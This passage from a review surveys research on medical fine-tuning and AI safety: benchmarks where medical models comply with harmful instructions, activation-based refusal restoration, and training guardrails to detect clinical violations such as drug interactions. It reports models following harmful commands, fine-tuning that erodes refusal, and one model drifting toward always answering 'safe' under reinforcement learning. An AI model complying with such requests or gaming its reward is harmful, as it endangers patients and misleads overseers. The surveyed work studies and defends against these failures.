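Most research on medical fine-tuning and safety tests whether a model declines harmful requests, not how well it works as a checker. Medical fine-tuning hasn't made models reliably safer in these tests, and some medical models did much worse than their general-purpose counterparts. People often cite these results in arguments about checkers because they come from similar comparisons and also concern "safety", but they are only indirect evidence about checkers.

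### Declining a request and recognising a violation

To decline a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm and then refuse to help, and it can fail at either step. A checker only has to recognise harm, but it has to do so in someone else's text. Many of the violations it looks for are honest mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point in a dose, so the wording shows no bad intent that would make them easier to detect.

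Recognising a harmful request and refusing it are also partly separate inside a model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, and found one direction in them that tracks whether an instruction is harmful and another that triggers refusal. Pushing the activations along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgment of harm. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely affected the internal signal for harm. A model that complies with a harmful request may therefore still be able to recognise the harm.

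The studies below used general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-R1 to judge the answers in their main tests. None used a medical model as a checker.

### The robotic health attendant study

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 models as the controller of a simulated robot in a patient's room. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or to give one patient another patient's medicine. It could refuse or reply with actions for the robot. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The violation rate, which is the share of responses that broke them, averaged 54.4%.

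The study compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. The medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.451). Only 7 of the 14 medical models had a lower rate than their counterparts.

Medical fine-tuning may still affect safety, because the small average combines changes in opposite directions. UltraMedical models had lower violation rates than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models had higher ones. The 4B version of MedGemma did worse than its counterpart, and the 27B version did better.

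A model's size and release date predicted its safety better than whether it was a medical model. Among open-weight models, violation rates were about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in size (on a logarithmic scale) and 13 points lower for each standard deviation later in release date.

### Two tests in which medical models did worse

*JMedEthicBench* tests how well models hold to medical ethics over three turns of a conversation in Japanese. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JMedEthicBench*, had two general-purpose models score each reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). Their controlled comparison used II-Medical, a medical model fine-tuned from Qwen3:

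| Size | Qwen3 | II-Medical | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 5.60 | 4.50 | −1.10 |
| 32B | 6.40 | 4.85 | −1.55 |

Larger models were generally safer on this test, but the 32B medical model still scored below the 8B general-purpose one. Both pairs involve the same developer's training, so the result may not apply to other medical models. The test also included MedGemma, but not the Gemma models it should be compared with.

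The medical models also did poorly in English. Liu and colleagues ran six of them on an equivalent English test and counted the conversations in which every reply scored above 2. The share was 8% to 16% in English and 14% to 36% in Japanese. They didn't run the general-purpose models in English, so this doesn't show whether the gap between Qwen3 and II-Medical exists there too.

The largest difference appears on MedHarm, a set of 1,100 dangerous medical questions on subjects such as poisoning and overdose. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models gave unsafe answers, and how often those answers contained guidance concrete enough to act on. The table shows five versions of Llama 3.1 8B. "Instruct" is the standard chat version, which has had general safety training.

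| Model | Starting point | Unsafe answers | Actionable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 59.7% | Not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | Instruct version | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| UltraMedical | Instruct version | 61.2% | 47.5% |
| Aloe Beta | Llama 3.1 8B | 23.9% | 19.4% |

UltraMedical gave unsafe answers about as often as the original model, which had no safety training. Another medical fine-tune of the same Instruct model lost very little safety, so a large loss isn't inevitable.

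Aloe's rate of unsafe answers is 23.9%, compared with 59.7% for the original model and 1.6% for the ordinary chat model. Li, Sun and colleagues describe Aloe as an exception in which fine-tuning improved safety, because its rate is far below the original model's. They attribute the improvement to safety examples in its training data. But for a hospital choosing between Aloe and the ordinary chat model, the chat model is safer by this measure.

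This may also help explain the differences between model families in the robot study. According to the MedHarm paper's list of models, OpenBioLLM and Aloe both start from models without general safety training. If the robot study compared them with chat models that had this training, the lack of it would partly explain their higher violation rates. Nakao and Takemoto didn't test this.

UltraMedical was safer than its general-purpose counterpart in the robot study but far less safe on MedHarm. Some of this conflict is probably due to how safe the general-purpose models were to begin with. Every Llama model in the robot study had a violation rate above 60%, so the general-purpose versions had little safety to lose. On MedHarm, the Instruct model answered almost everything safely. The robot test also required models to write action plans in a fixed format. Warner and colleagues noticed that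 medical models are more likely to ignore formatting instructions, and a model that can't produce a usable plan might look safer than it is.

### How fine-tuning can undo safety training

A chat model learns to refuse harmful requests late in its development. Medical fine-tuning then changes many of the same parameters, usually with examples in which every question gets a helpful answer. Because these examples never reward refusal, fine-tuning can overwrite the model's tendency to refuse even when the data contains nothing harmful. Nakao and Takemoto propose this explanation for their results, and Liu and colleagues mention it as a possibility, but neither study tested it.

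*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on harmless exam questions from MedQA. Before fine-tuning, the model complied with about 7% of harmful requests. Afterwards, it complied with 33% to 38% on three general safety tests. But its score for showing awareness that a request was harmful stayed around 0.93 out of 1, which fits the finding that refusal can weaken more than recognition.

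They then tried to protect the refusal behaviour during training. The method first identifies the part of the model's activations involved in refusal, and then penalises changes to that part:

L = L(task) + λ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

Here L(task) is the ordinary training loss, h and h′ are the activations before and after the learned change, P keeps only the part involved in refusal, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this method, the model refused 95% to 96% of harmful requests, and its MedQA accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 79.2% for the unprotected model. But the unprotected model was fine-tuned with a different technique, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

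Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, approached the problem from the other end, by repairing models that others had already fine-tuned. They calculated a refusal direction r from the original chat model, by subtracting its average activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. They then altered the medical model's weights so that an activation h becomes:

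h′ = h + βr, where β = α rᵀΠh

α sets the strength of the change. Π keeps the part of h that is typical of harmful prompts, so the push towards refusal is strong for those prompts and close to zero for most others.

The repair reduced the share of unsafe answers to harmful medical requests from 28.8% to 11.6% in a medical version of Llama 2, and from 20.0% to 5.4% in a medical version of Gemma 2. Scores on two medical question sets didn't change. Since the repair involved no new training, fine-tuning seems to have weakened the models' ability to refuse but left much of it intact.

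But the result doesn't show how much safety these models lost, because the paper doesn't report the original chat models' scores on the medical requests. The medical Llama 2 still refused all 100 plainly worded requests in a general safety test, so its failures on medical requests may come partly from a gap in the original safety training. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025) gives some support for this with sample responses in which four models without healthcare-specific safety training tended to go along with a seriously dangerous healthcare request.

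One measurement by Chhabra and colleagues is more directly relevant to checkers. They compared how well the activations of Llama 2 and its medical version separated 200 harmful prompts from 200 harmless ones, measured as the distance between the two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. The medical version separated the groups less clearly, even along a direction calculated without reference to refusal, so fine-tuning may have weakened this model's recognition of harmful prompts as well. The comparison covers one model from 2023, and the harmful prompts were general requests, not clinical errors.

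### Adding safety training to medical training

*SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026) shows that a medical model can become safer than the model it was built from. The team fine-tuned the general-purpose Qwen3-32B on clinical questions and material on safety and ethics. The clinical part contained about 320,000 exam-style questions with worked reasoning, reviewed by physicians. The team then used reinforcement learning on some 10,000 risky queries, rewarding answers that followed medical ethics.

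| Test | Qwen3-32B | After fine-tuning | SafeMed-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams, average | 77.7% | 78.3% | 79.6% |
| MedSafetyBench risk (lower is safer) | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| MedSafety score | 65.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| MedEthics score | 64.7 | 80.0 | 80.7 |

Medical knowledge and safety improved together, so improving one doesn't necessarily reduce the other. Most of the safety gain came in the first stage, when the model trained on clinical and safety material together. The experiment didn't include a model trained on the clinical questions alone, so it can't show how much the safety material added or whether safety would have fallen without it.

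The largest gains, on the MedSafety and MedEthics tests, may partly reflect familiarity with the training material. The tests cover nine areas of safety and eleven of ethics, the same numbers as SafeMed-R1's training material. The improvement was smaller on MedSafetyBench, which other researchers created. A later general-purpose Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 1.16 on that benchmark, close to SafeMed-R1's 1.10, without SafeMed-R1's medical and safety training.

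In another part of the study, three experts rated answers to 30 patient cases, each containing a medication hazard such as a dosing error or a dangerous combination. They gave SafeMed-R1 a median of 5 out of 5 for medication safety, compared with 4 for junior doctors. But every case contained a hazard, so the test can't measure false alarms. It also didn't include Qwen3-32B, so it doesn't show whether the training helped.

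### What the results mean for a checker

A model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how well it detects violations. When Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly, MedGemma 4B's refusal rate on harmless instructions rose from 7.0% to 96.3%. GPT-5.4 still found violations in at least 72% of MedGemma's responses to harmful instructions. A checker that behaved this way would flag nearly every correct record.

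Safer answers and better detection also don't go together consistently across models. MedGemma 27B was safer than its counterpart as a robot controller but caught fewer faults in Ghafouri's agent trajectories. UltraMedical showed the opposite pattern. The version built on Llama 3.1 did very badly on MedHarm, while an 8B version built on Llama 3 was slightly better than Llama 3.1 at telling faulty clinical notes from correct ones.

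A hospital can also give the two tasks to different models. Li, Sun and colleagues ran three small general-purpose guardrails, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on the MedHarm questions. Each flagged about 95% or more of them, including many that the much larger UltraMedical answered unsafely. They also blocked up to about 7% of ordinary medical exam questions. Recognising a dangerous question is much easier than finding a wrong dose in a patient's record, so these figures don't show that the guardrails could check prescriptions.

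The refusal studies matter most when a checker also explains its decisions to patients, suggests corrected orders or carries out actions, because its own output can then cause harm. A hospital would need to test that output separately, and again after any further fine-tuning. For a checker that only labels records, the refusal results are a reason to test whether fine-tuning has damaged its ability to recognize violations, but a hospital can't use them to predict the checker's sensitivity or false-alarm rate.

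## Does training on labelled violations work better than training on medical knowledge?

In tests so far, training on labelled violations has usually made models much better at detecting violations, while training on medical text and exam questions has brought small gains or none. When a medical model and a general-purpose one are trained on the same labelled cases, they perform about equally well. But many of these tests closely resemble the training data, and the best general-purpose models perform nearly as well as the best medical guardrail without any special training.

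### The same labels for a medical and a general-purpose model

Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *MedGuardBench*. They trained 12 open models to check prescriptions. Four were general-purpose models, seven were general guardrails and one was the medical model MedGemma 4B. Each case describes a patient in 20 fields, such as age, allergies, kidney function and current medicines, and gives one prescription. The model has to decide whether the prescription is safe for that patient and name any risks from a list of 17.

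Claude wrote the 5,001 cases from drug reference pages. About half of the safe cases contain something that looks risky but isn't, such as an abnormal test result irrelevant to the drug. Five medical students reviewed 507 cases, first labelling them without seeing the existing labels, and agreement on the verdict was almost perfect. The training cases cover 65 drugs and the 729 test cases cover 11 others, so a model can't pass by memorising which training drugs are dangerous.

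The models first learned to imitate explanations written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which go through the 17 risks in order and point to the patient detail behind each one. The researchers then tried two kinds of further training separately on the resulting models. One, context unrolling, taught the models to write down the evidence about each risk before deciding whether to flag it. The other was reinforcement learning that rewarded naming the right risks.

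The table shows the share of unsafe and safe prescriptions that two models of similar size flagged, and the difference in percentage points:

| Training | Qwen3 4B: unsafe / safe flagged | Difference | MedGemma 4B: unsafe / safe flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% / 10.0% | 65.2 | 92.3% / 38.6% | 53.7 |
| Explanations | 98.4% / 24.6% | 73.8 | 97.9% / 26.0% | 71.9 |
| Explanations, then context unrolling | 97.1% / 17.1% | 80.0 | 97.4% / 17.4% | 80.0 |
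| Explanations, then reinforcement learning | 95.5% / 12.9% | 82.6 | 98.2% / 16.3% | 81.9 |

Before this training, MedGemma caught more unsafe prescriptions than Qwen3 but also flagged almost four times as many safe ones. Afterwards, the two performed almost equally well. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical knowledge, because MedGemma builds on Gemma 3, which the researchers didn't test. MedGemma's medical knowledge could have made up for a weaker starting point. Still, it didn't give MedGemma an advantage over a general-purpose model trained on the same few thousand labelled cases.

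Training on the labels also mattered more than model size. Without that training, Llama 3.3, a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters, flagged 88.1% of unsafe prescriptions and 33.4% of safe ones, a difference of 54.7 points. Every trained version in the table had a larger difference.

Part of the change comes from a lower threshold for flagging prescriptions. After the first step, Qwen3 flagged 23 percentage points more of the unsafe prescriptions, but also 15 points more of the safe ones. Reinforcement learning then removed most of the extra false alarms. If 5% of prescriptions were unsafe, about 28% of Qwen3's warnings would be correct both before training and after reinforcement learning. But it would miss under 5% of unsafe prescriptions after reinforcement learning, down from about 25% before training.

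Khosravi and colleagues also tested whether the models were using the patient's details by deleting the patient profile. This hardly changed the verdicts of untrained models, but the trained models got much worse. For six of the models, they also trained a second copy on the same cases without the profile, and its accuracy was 12 to 20 points lower. The trained models had therefore learned to compare the prescription with the patient, which they hadn't done reliably before training, however much they knew about drugs.

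One result favours medical knowledge. It comes from a further test of some of the models on real patient data from four public sources, with hazards defined by fixed rules. Untrained MedGemma named the correct hazard for 89% to 93% of patients, compared with 0% to 13% for three untrained models without medical specialisation. However, this measure doesn't penalise a model for also naming irrelevant hazards, and MedGemma had flagged 39% of safe prescriptions in the main test. Even for the trained models, only 27% to 41% of the risks they named on real patients were correct.

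### Do the labels have to come from the field?

A model might learn to detect violations equally well from labelled examples on any subject. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, describe a guardrail for finance, medicine and law, and their experiments separate the effect of examples from these fields from the effect of general ones. Their dataset has 58,928 examples, of which 2,275 form the test set. They produced the specialised examples in four steps:

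1. They collected about 766,000 page titles from Wikipedia and used software, GPT-4o and three human annotators to narrow them down to 2,646 technical terms.
2. GPT-4o wrote harmful requests around each term, and harmless questions based on Wikipedia articles.
3. Mistral 7B, an older model that rarely refuses, answered the requests, and Gemma 3 27B wrote refusals.
4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max each assigned every example to one of 13 kinds of harm or to "unharmful". An example stayed in only if at least two of them chose the same category.

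One of the terms is "haircut", which in finance means a reduction applied to an asset's value to allow for risk. A model that hasn't learned this meaning will treat a request for ways to hide large haircuts as harmless. The training set contains 19,907 specialised examples like this and 36,746 general ones, taken from real conversations with chatbots and from existing safety datasets.

The comparison below uses F1 on the whole test set. WildGuard is a general guardrail with 7 billion parameters, the same size as ExpGuard.

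| Guardrail | Requests | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 77.4 |
| ExpGuard without specialised examples | 85.3 | 92.0 |
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 92.7 |

The specialised examples add 8.0 points on requests but only 0.7 on responses. When Choi and colleagues trained ExpGuard three times with different random seeds, its F1 on responses ranged from 91.4 to 93.3, so a difference of 0.7 could easily be due to chance. On requests, all three runs scored 93.3. ExpGuard also scores higher than WildGuard on the medical part alone, with 91.2 against 81.0 on requests and 86.2 against 62.8 on responses, and it leads in finance and law too.

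ExpGuard's 15-point lead over WildGuard on responses therefore has little to do with the specialised examples. Much of it comes from the models' different thresholds for flagging a response. ExpGuard flags 6.8% of safe responses and misses 10.5% of harmful ones, while WildGuard flags 1.1% and misses 37.1%. With thresholds set so that each flags 1% of safe responses, both catch 64.2% of harmful ones, and on medical responses WildGuard catches 47.7% and ExpGuard 42.7%. When each flags 5% of safe responses, ExpGuard catches 86.6% of harmful ones and WildGuard 82.0%. Aegis-Guard, another general guardrail, scored higher than WildGuard on responses, at 87.2.

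ExpGuard's advantage over WildGuard on requests remains when the threshold changes. When each guardrail flags 1% of safe requests, ExpGuard catches 86.2% of harmful ones and WildGuard catches 67.0%. A likely but untested reason for the difference between requests and responses is that technical language can hide the purpose of a request, while a harmful response is often easy to recognize because it complies.

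The test is better evidence about detecting malicious requests than about detecting the honest mistakes that a clinical checker mostly has to find. One of the harmful medical examples is a question about how to use features of a brain scan to mislead doctors about a patient's condition.

The labels should also be treated with caution. Domain experts, who were co-authors of the paper and worked at a bank, checked only the financial part of the test set. They agreed very closely with the models' labels, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.89 for requests and 0.98 for responses. But they could see the existing labels as they worked, which may have influenced them.

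High agreement in finance doesn't guarantee good labels in medicine, where the three models disagreed more often and no expert checked the labels. All three chose the same category for about 50% of the generated medical examples, compared with 76% of the financial ones. The researchers discarded 8% of the medical examples and 2% of the financial ones because no two models agreed.

The main comparison also covers only moderation services and other guardrails, not frontier general-purpose models (the most capable ones available). Three large general-purpose models supplied the labels, so ExpGuard mostly learned to reproduce their judgments. A bank or hospital could presumably get similar verdicts by asking such models directly, though at a higher cost per check. Training is attractive here because it lets a small model, which is cheaper to run, detect violations well. A version of ExpGuard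 with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 89.6 on requests and 92.7 on responses, higher than every other guardrail in the comparison.

### How LingSante MedGuard learns from seven teachers

ExpGuard was trained only to give verdicts, whereas the LingSante MedGuard Team also taught its medical guardrail the separate skills that a verdict may depend on. The team started from the general-purpose model Qwen3.5, in versions with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and first trained seven specialised models as teachers.

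One of them, the guardrail teacher, learned from medical answers labelled safe or unsafe, with reasons. Its training covered medical safety, compliance with laws and professional rules, and medical ethics. Many of the examples came in pairs, in which the unsafe answer differs from the safe one only in the part that causes the violation. The other six teachers are "capability experts", and each practises one skill:

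- **Rules:** decide which requirement applies to a case and whether the answer meets it.
- **Numbers:** check formulas, units and results, and recognise when information is missing.
- **Hallucinations:** decide whether the text or image provided supports a claim.
- **Evidence:** search medical literature and judge a claim by what it finds.
- **Location:** identify the sentence that contains the error, or the place where a warning is missing.
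- **Reading reports:** extract test names, values and units from medical images and documents.

For example, one medical answer contained an error in calculating a patient's liver disease score. Labelling the answer "unsafe" shows a model that something is wrong, but not how to find the mistake. The numbers expert is trained to find the patient's values, choose the formula and repeat the calculation.

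The team then combined the seven teachers into one student model in two stages. In the first stage, the teacher responsible for each task answered that task's training examples, and the student learned to imitate those answers through supervised fine-tuning.

This stage has a weakness. The student practises continuing from the teachers' text, but in use it has to continue from its own, which may already contain a mistake. In the second stage, called on-policy distillation, the student therefore writes its own answer and the responsible teacher assesses every token of it. For a token uₜ, the signal is

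Aₜ = log q(uₜ) − log p(uₜ)

Here q is the probability the teacher gives the token and p is the probability the student gave it, both based on the text so far. Training makes the token more likely if Aₜ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the student gives "safe" a probability of 80% and writes it, but the teacher gives it only 20%. Then Aₜ = log(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ −1.4, and training makes the student less likely to write "safe" in that position.

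After training, the student works alone, so a hospital would run one model and not eight.

### Medical text compared with labelled answers

The rules expert allows a rare comparison of the two kinds of training within one project. It goes through continued pretraining on medical literature, clinical guidelines and safety protocols, then fine-tuning on answers labelled safe or unsafe, and finally reinforcement learning on choosing and applying rules.

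The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe answers. On balanced test sets like these, random guessing scores about 50, and giving every answer the same verdict scores about 33. "Clinical operations" covers errors in treatment and procedures. The overall average also includes compliance and ethics.

| Training | Overall average (4B / 9B / 27B) | Clinical operations (4B / 9B / 27B) |
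|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 / 79.4 / 84.0 | 72.1 / 76.9 / 82.3 |
| Medical text | 81.4 / 85.0 / 87.0 | 71.5 / 79.7 / 79.0 |
| Labelled answers | 85.0 / 87.3 / 89.3 | 81.8 / 86.0 / 87.0 |
| All three steps | 88.4 / 86.6 / 90.9 | 85.3 / 83.6 / 88.5 |

Training on medical text raised the overall average at every model size, but it made two of the three models slightly worse at detecting errors in clinical operations. The models trained on labelled answers were 5 to 10 points better at detecting those errors than the untrained ones.

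The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of labels from that of medical text. The medical text had some labelled answers mixed into it, to stop the models from forgetting how to follow instructions, so labels may explain part of its benefit. The LingSante MedGuard Team also doesn't make clear whether the models in the third row were trained on the medical text first. If they were, the labels added only 2 to 4 points to the overall average, which for the two larger models is less than the text added. On clinical operations, the labels helped much more than the text, whether or not the models were trained on the text first.

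Models trained on labelled answers and rules also got better at applying rules they hadn't practised on. The team trained the rules expert on compliance and ethics only, then tested it on clinical operations. The 4B version scored 86.2, compared with 77.4 for the untrained model. The 27B version gained less, and almost nothing when ethics was the area left out of training.

The location expert's results allow a rough comparison with MedGemma on clinical notes. The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5 on notes with labelled errors and tested it on 597 exam-based notes from MEDEC, the benchmark that Zhang and Beheshti also used. If half of the notes are faulty, a checker's accuracy a is the average of its sensitivity S and the share of correct notes it passes, 1 − F. This gives

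Δ = S − F = 2a − 1

The 27B model's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 76.9%, so its Δ rose from about 0.12 to about 0.54. In Zhang and Beheshti's test with the neutral prompt, Δ was 0.02 for Gemma and 0.19 for MedGemma.

Training on labelled errors therefore brought a much larger gain than medical tuning did, though the two tests used different base models and prompts. The training notes also came partly from MEDEC, so the model could learn what kinds of errors MEDEC's creators tended to plant. Real errors in a hospital may be different.

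### What each part of the training adds

To evaluate the finished guardrail, the team built LingSante MedGuardBench, which is unrelated to the similarly named benchmark by Khosravi and colleagues. It contains 7,294 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same medical question, and one violates a specific requirement. The team adapted the pairs from five public datasets and divided them into 11 subsets, eight with text only and three with images. Licensed physicians reviewed 500 examples in each of the three areas and agreed with 98.6% of the labels for safety, 96.0% for compliance and 99.2% for ethics.

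The main score is the average F1 across subsets, which all count equally. The two ethics subsets therefore make up a quarter of the text score, although they contain only 266 of the 7,294 pairs. Average F1 on the eight text subsets rose as follows:

| Model | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 without training | 74.5 | 71.4 | 76.5 |
| First stage without the experts' data | 77.8 | 78.4 | 78.9 |
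| First stage with the experts' data | 78.9 | 79.1 | 83.0 |
| Both stages | 80.4 | 80.3 | 86.5 |

In the 27B model, training on safe and unsafe verdicts alone accounts for 2.4 of the 10.0 points gained, the experts' data adds 4.1, and the second stage adds 3.5. In the 9B model, the verdicts account for 7.0 of the 8.9 points gained. This may be because the 27B model could already recognise most of what a model learns from the verdicts and had more to gain from practice at specific checks.

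Medical knowledge may not have made the difference at 27B, because most of the experts' data consists of practice at checking, and much of it is itself labelled. The hallucination expert, for example, trains on pairs of answers that differ by one false claim. When the team removed one expert's data at a time from the 4B model's training, removing the hallucination data lowered the average over all 11 subsets the most, from 81.7 to 80.0. Removing the rules data lowered it by 1.2 points, the report-reading data by 0.8, and each of the other three by 0.5.

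These six losses add up to 5.2 points, yet removing all six kinds of data together lowered the score by only 1.8. The skills probably overlap, so the others can partly make up for a missing one. Some of the small differences may also be due to chance, since the team reports no repeat runs. Removing data also leaves the model with less to train on, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the loss of a particular skill.

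Training on labelled violations can make a checker worse if the training method rewards a shortcut. In one experiment, the team replaced the second stage with reinforcement learning that rewarded results directly. The 4B model drifted towards answering "safe", and its text score dropped from 78.9 to 66.7, well below that of the untrained model. Averaging the parameters of the seven specialised 4B models, which takes no further training, gave a score of 71.9.

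### How the guardrail compares with other models

The finished 27B guardrail has the highest average of all the models that the LingSante MedGuard Team tested on the eight text subsets:

| Model | Type | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LingSante MedGuard 27B | Medical guardrail | 86.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | General-purpose | 84.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General-purpose | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General-purpose | 79.2 |
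| Qwen3.5 27B | General-purpose | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | General guardrail | 64.8 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Medical model | 64.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | General guardrail | 55.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | General guardrail | 53.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | Medical model | 53.7 |

The medical models did badly. On one set of clinical safety cases, HuatuoGPT-o1 judged both answers correctly in 1.8% of pairs and Baichuan-M2 in 15.0%. Qwen3.5 4B, which is much smaller than Baichuan-M2 and has no medical specialisation, judged both correctly in 56.8%.

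This comparison doesn't show that medical training caused the difference, because both medical models are older than Qwen3.5, HuatuoGPT-o1 is also small, and the team didn't test the models these two were built from. Some of the failures may also come from formatting, a problem that Warner and colleagues noticed in medical models. On the MEDEC notes, where an unreadable verdict counts as wrong, Baichuan-M2's accuracy was 14.6%, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

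The general guardrails did no better, even though their developers trained them on labelled violations. Those labels cover subjects such as violence, weapons and self-harm, and training on them evidently doesn't help much in detecting a medical answer that sounds helpful but breaks a clinical rule. The best of these guardrails, gpt-oss-safeguard, is the one designed to apply whatever policy the user supplies. Labelled violations help most when they are the kind the checker will have to find.

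The guardrail's 2.0-point lead over Claude Fable 5 is the least secure part of the comparison. The same team built the guardrail and the benchmark, and it made many of the training pairs the same way as the test pairs, by changing only one part of an answer. The guardrail could learn what such changes look like from thousands of examples, while Claude Fable 5 presumably had none. The team kept the benchmark's prescription cases out of the training data but didn't fully check for overlap between the training and test data. The public version of the benchmark doesn't include the training data, so other researchers can't use it to do that check.

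One of the eight subsets, on compliance, also used different test cases for the trained guardrails and for some of the other models. Without that subset, the guardrail averages 85.0 and Claude Fable 5 averages 82.6, so the difference in test cases doesn't explain the guardrail's lead. Both models did much worse on the two prescription subsets than on the other six.

A further test gives some evidence that the guardrail learned more than the style of its own benchmark. The models judged the safety of each medical reasoning chain in 1,405 pairs from MedPRMBench, a dataset for assessing individual reasoning steps. Training raised macro-F1 from 67.6 to 82.0 at 4B, from 66.1 to 85.1 at 9B and from 72.8 to 84.4 at 27B. Part of the increase at 9B came from better formatting, since 20% of the untrained model's outputs were invalid and counted as errors.

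The gains were uneven, however. The 27B guardrail beat its base model on only four of the seven sources of questions, and its score on questions about research papers from PubMedQA fell from 84.1 to 71.9. The 4B and 9B guardrails improved on all seven sources. The team didn't run Claude Fable 5 or any other frontier model on this test, so the test doesn't show whether the guardrail's lead would hold outside its own benchmark.

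That lead may be out of date, because leading AI companies have since released newer general-purpose models. A small lead over one frontier model is therefore a weak reason to choose the guardrail. The 10-point gain over Qwen3.5 27B is more useful to a hospital that wants to run a checker on its own computers, perhaps to keep patient records in-house. For that hospital, the evidence favours starting with a strong general-purpose model and training it on labelled examples of the errors it needs to catch.

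## Can specialised models detect violations that depend on several drugs or facts together?

Specialised models detect some of these violations, but the evidence that specialisation helps is weaker here than for medical violations in general. After training on 16,000 labelled drug-interaction records, the LingSante MedGuard guardrail was not much better than guessing on new interactions. It scored above 90 on all six text-only parts of the same benchmark that don't concern prescriptions. MedGemma was better than two general-purpose models at finding an interacting pair in a list of drugs, but worse at judging how serious an interaction was. Two other specialised models beat general-purpose ones at reviewing medicines, but the results for one don't separate errors in a single item from errors that involve several, and the results for the other don't show how many interactions it missed.

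### Why combinations are harder to check

A patient taking n medicines has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact. Suppose a checker judges each pair separately and wrongly flags a share F of the harmless ones. If its mistakes are independent, the share of safe regimens (full sets of medicines) with at least one false alarm is

R = 1 − (1 − F)^(n(n−1)/2)

For ten medicines and a false-alarm rate of 2% per pair, this gives a chance of 1 − 0.98⁴⁵, or about 60%, that the checker flags a safe regimen. The last column below shows the rate per pair at which it would flag only 5% of safe regimens.

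| Medicines | Pairs | Safe regimens flagged at 2% per pair | Rate per pair needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 11% | 0.85% |
| 7 | 21 | 35% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 45 | 60% | 0.11% |
| 15 | 105 | 88% | 0.05% |

Patients commonly take this many medicines. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites averages of 4 to 7 for outpatients and 7 to 15 for hospital inpatients.

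In practice, a checker's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A checker that is wrong about one drug may be wrong about several pairs that include that drug, so the false alarms would cluster in fewer patients. The average would still be 0.9 false alarms per patient on ten medicines. A language model can also read the whole list at once and give a single verdict. That avoids 45 separate chances of a false alarm, but the model may overlook the one dangerous pair.

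Contraindications are conditions that make a drug unsuitable for a particular patient, such as an active stomach ulcer in someone prescribed aspirin. The checker has to compare each drug with each relevant fact about the patient, so ten drugs and eight facts require 80 comparisons. The facts may be scattered through a conversation or a long record, and the prescription looks normal on its own.

Checking every pair of drugs can still miss a cumulative overdose. If three products each supply 1.5 g of paracetamol a day, any two supply 3 g, which is within a limit of 4 g, but all three supply 4.5 g. The checker therefore has to add up the doses across the whole list.

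### A test in which most models chose the wrong drug

*RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these tests of interactions and contraindications. The researchers collected 28,781 drug interactions and 6,725 contraindications from medical websites. A language model then wrote conversations between doctors and patients, each containing one of these risks. GPT-4 scored the conversations for realism and accuracy, and the researchers kept 1,380 on interactions and 1,063 on contraindications.

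Each case ends with a choice of three drugs. One is unrelated to the patient's symptoms, one treats them but carries the hidden risk, and one treats them without that risk. The model has to choose the most appropriate drug. The question doesn't mention interactions or contraindications, so it tests whether the model notices the risk without being told to look for one.

Zhao and colleagues tested eight general-purpose models and no medical ones. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 59.3% on contraindications and 38.1% on interactions. GPT-4 scored 42.9% and 30.4%. The average was 44.2% on contraindications and 28.2% on interactions. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

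Seven of the eight models scored below guessing on interactions, so they must have favoured wrong answers. They probably chose the drug that best fitted the illness and ignored the other medicine in the conversation. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 405B has 50 times as many parameters as the 8B version but scored only 5 points higher on interactions and 1 point higher on contraindications.

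The team's method of choosing safe drugs may also have misled the models. A drug counted as safe if it treated the same condition and the database did not list the relevant risk for it. This method favours drugs whose risks are poorly documented. The "safe" answer may sometimes be an obscure drug that a careful doctor wouldn't prescribe, while the "risky" one is the standard treatment with a manageable interaction.

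### The same cases as a test for checkers

The LingSante MedGuard Team turned these cases into two subsets of its own benchmark. It removed the unrelated drug and split each case into two items with the same conversation, one with the risky drug and one with the alternative. The checker receives one drug at a time and labels it safe or unsafe. This task is easier in one respect, because the checker is now asked to look for a risk.

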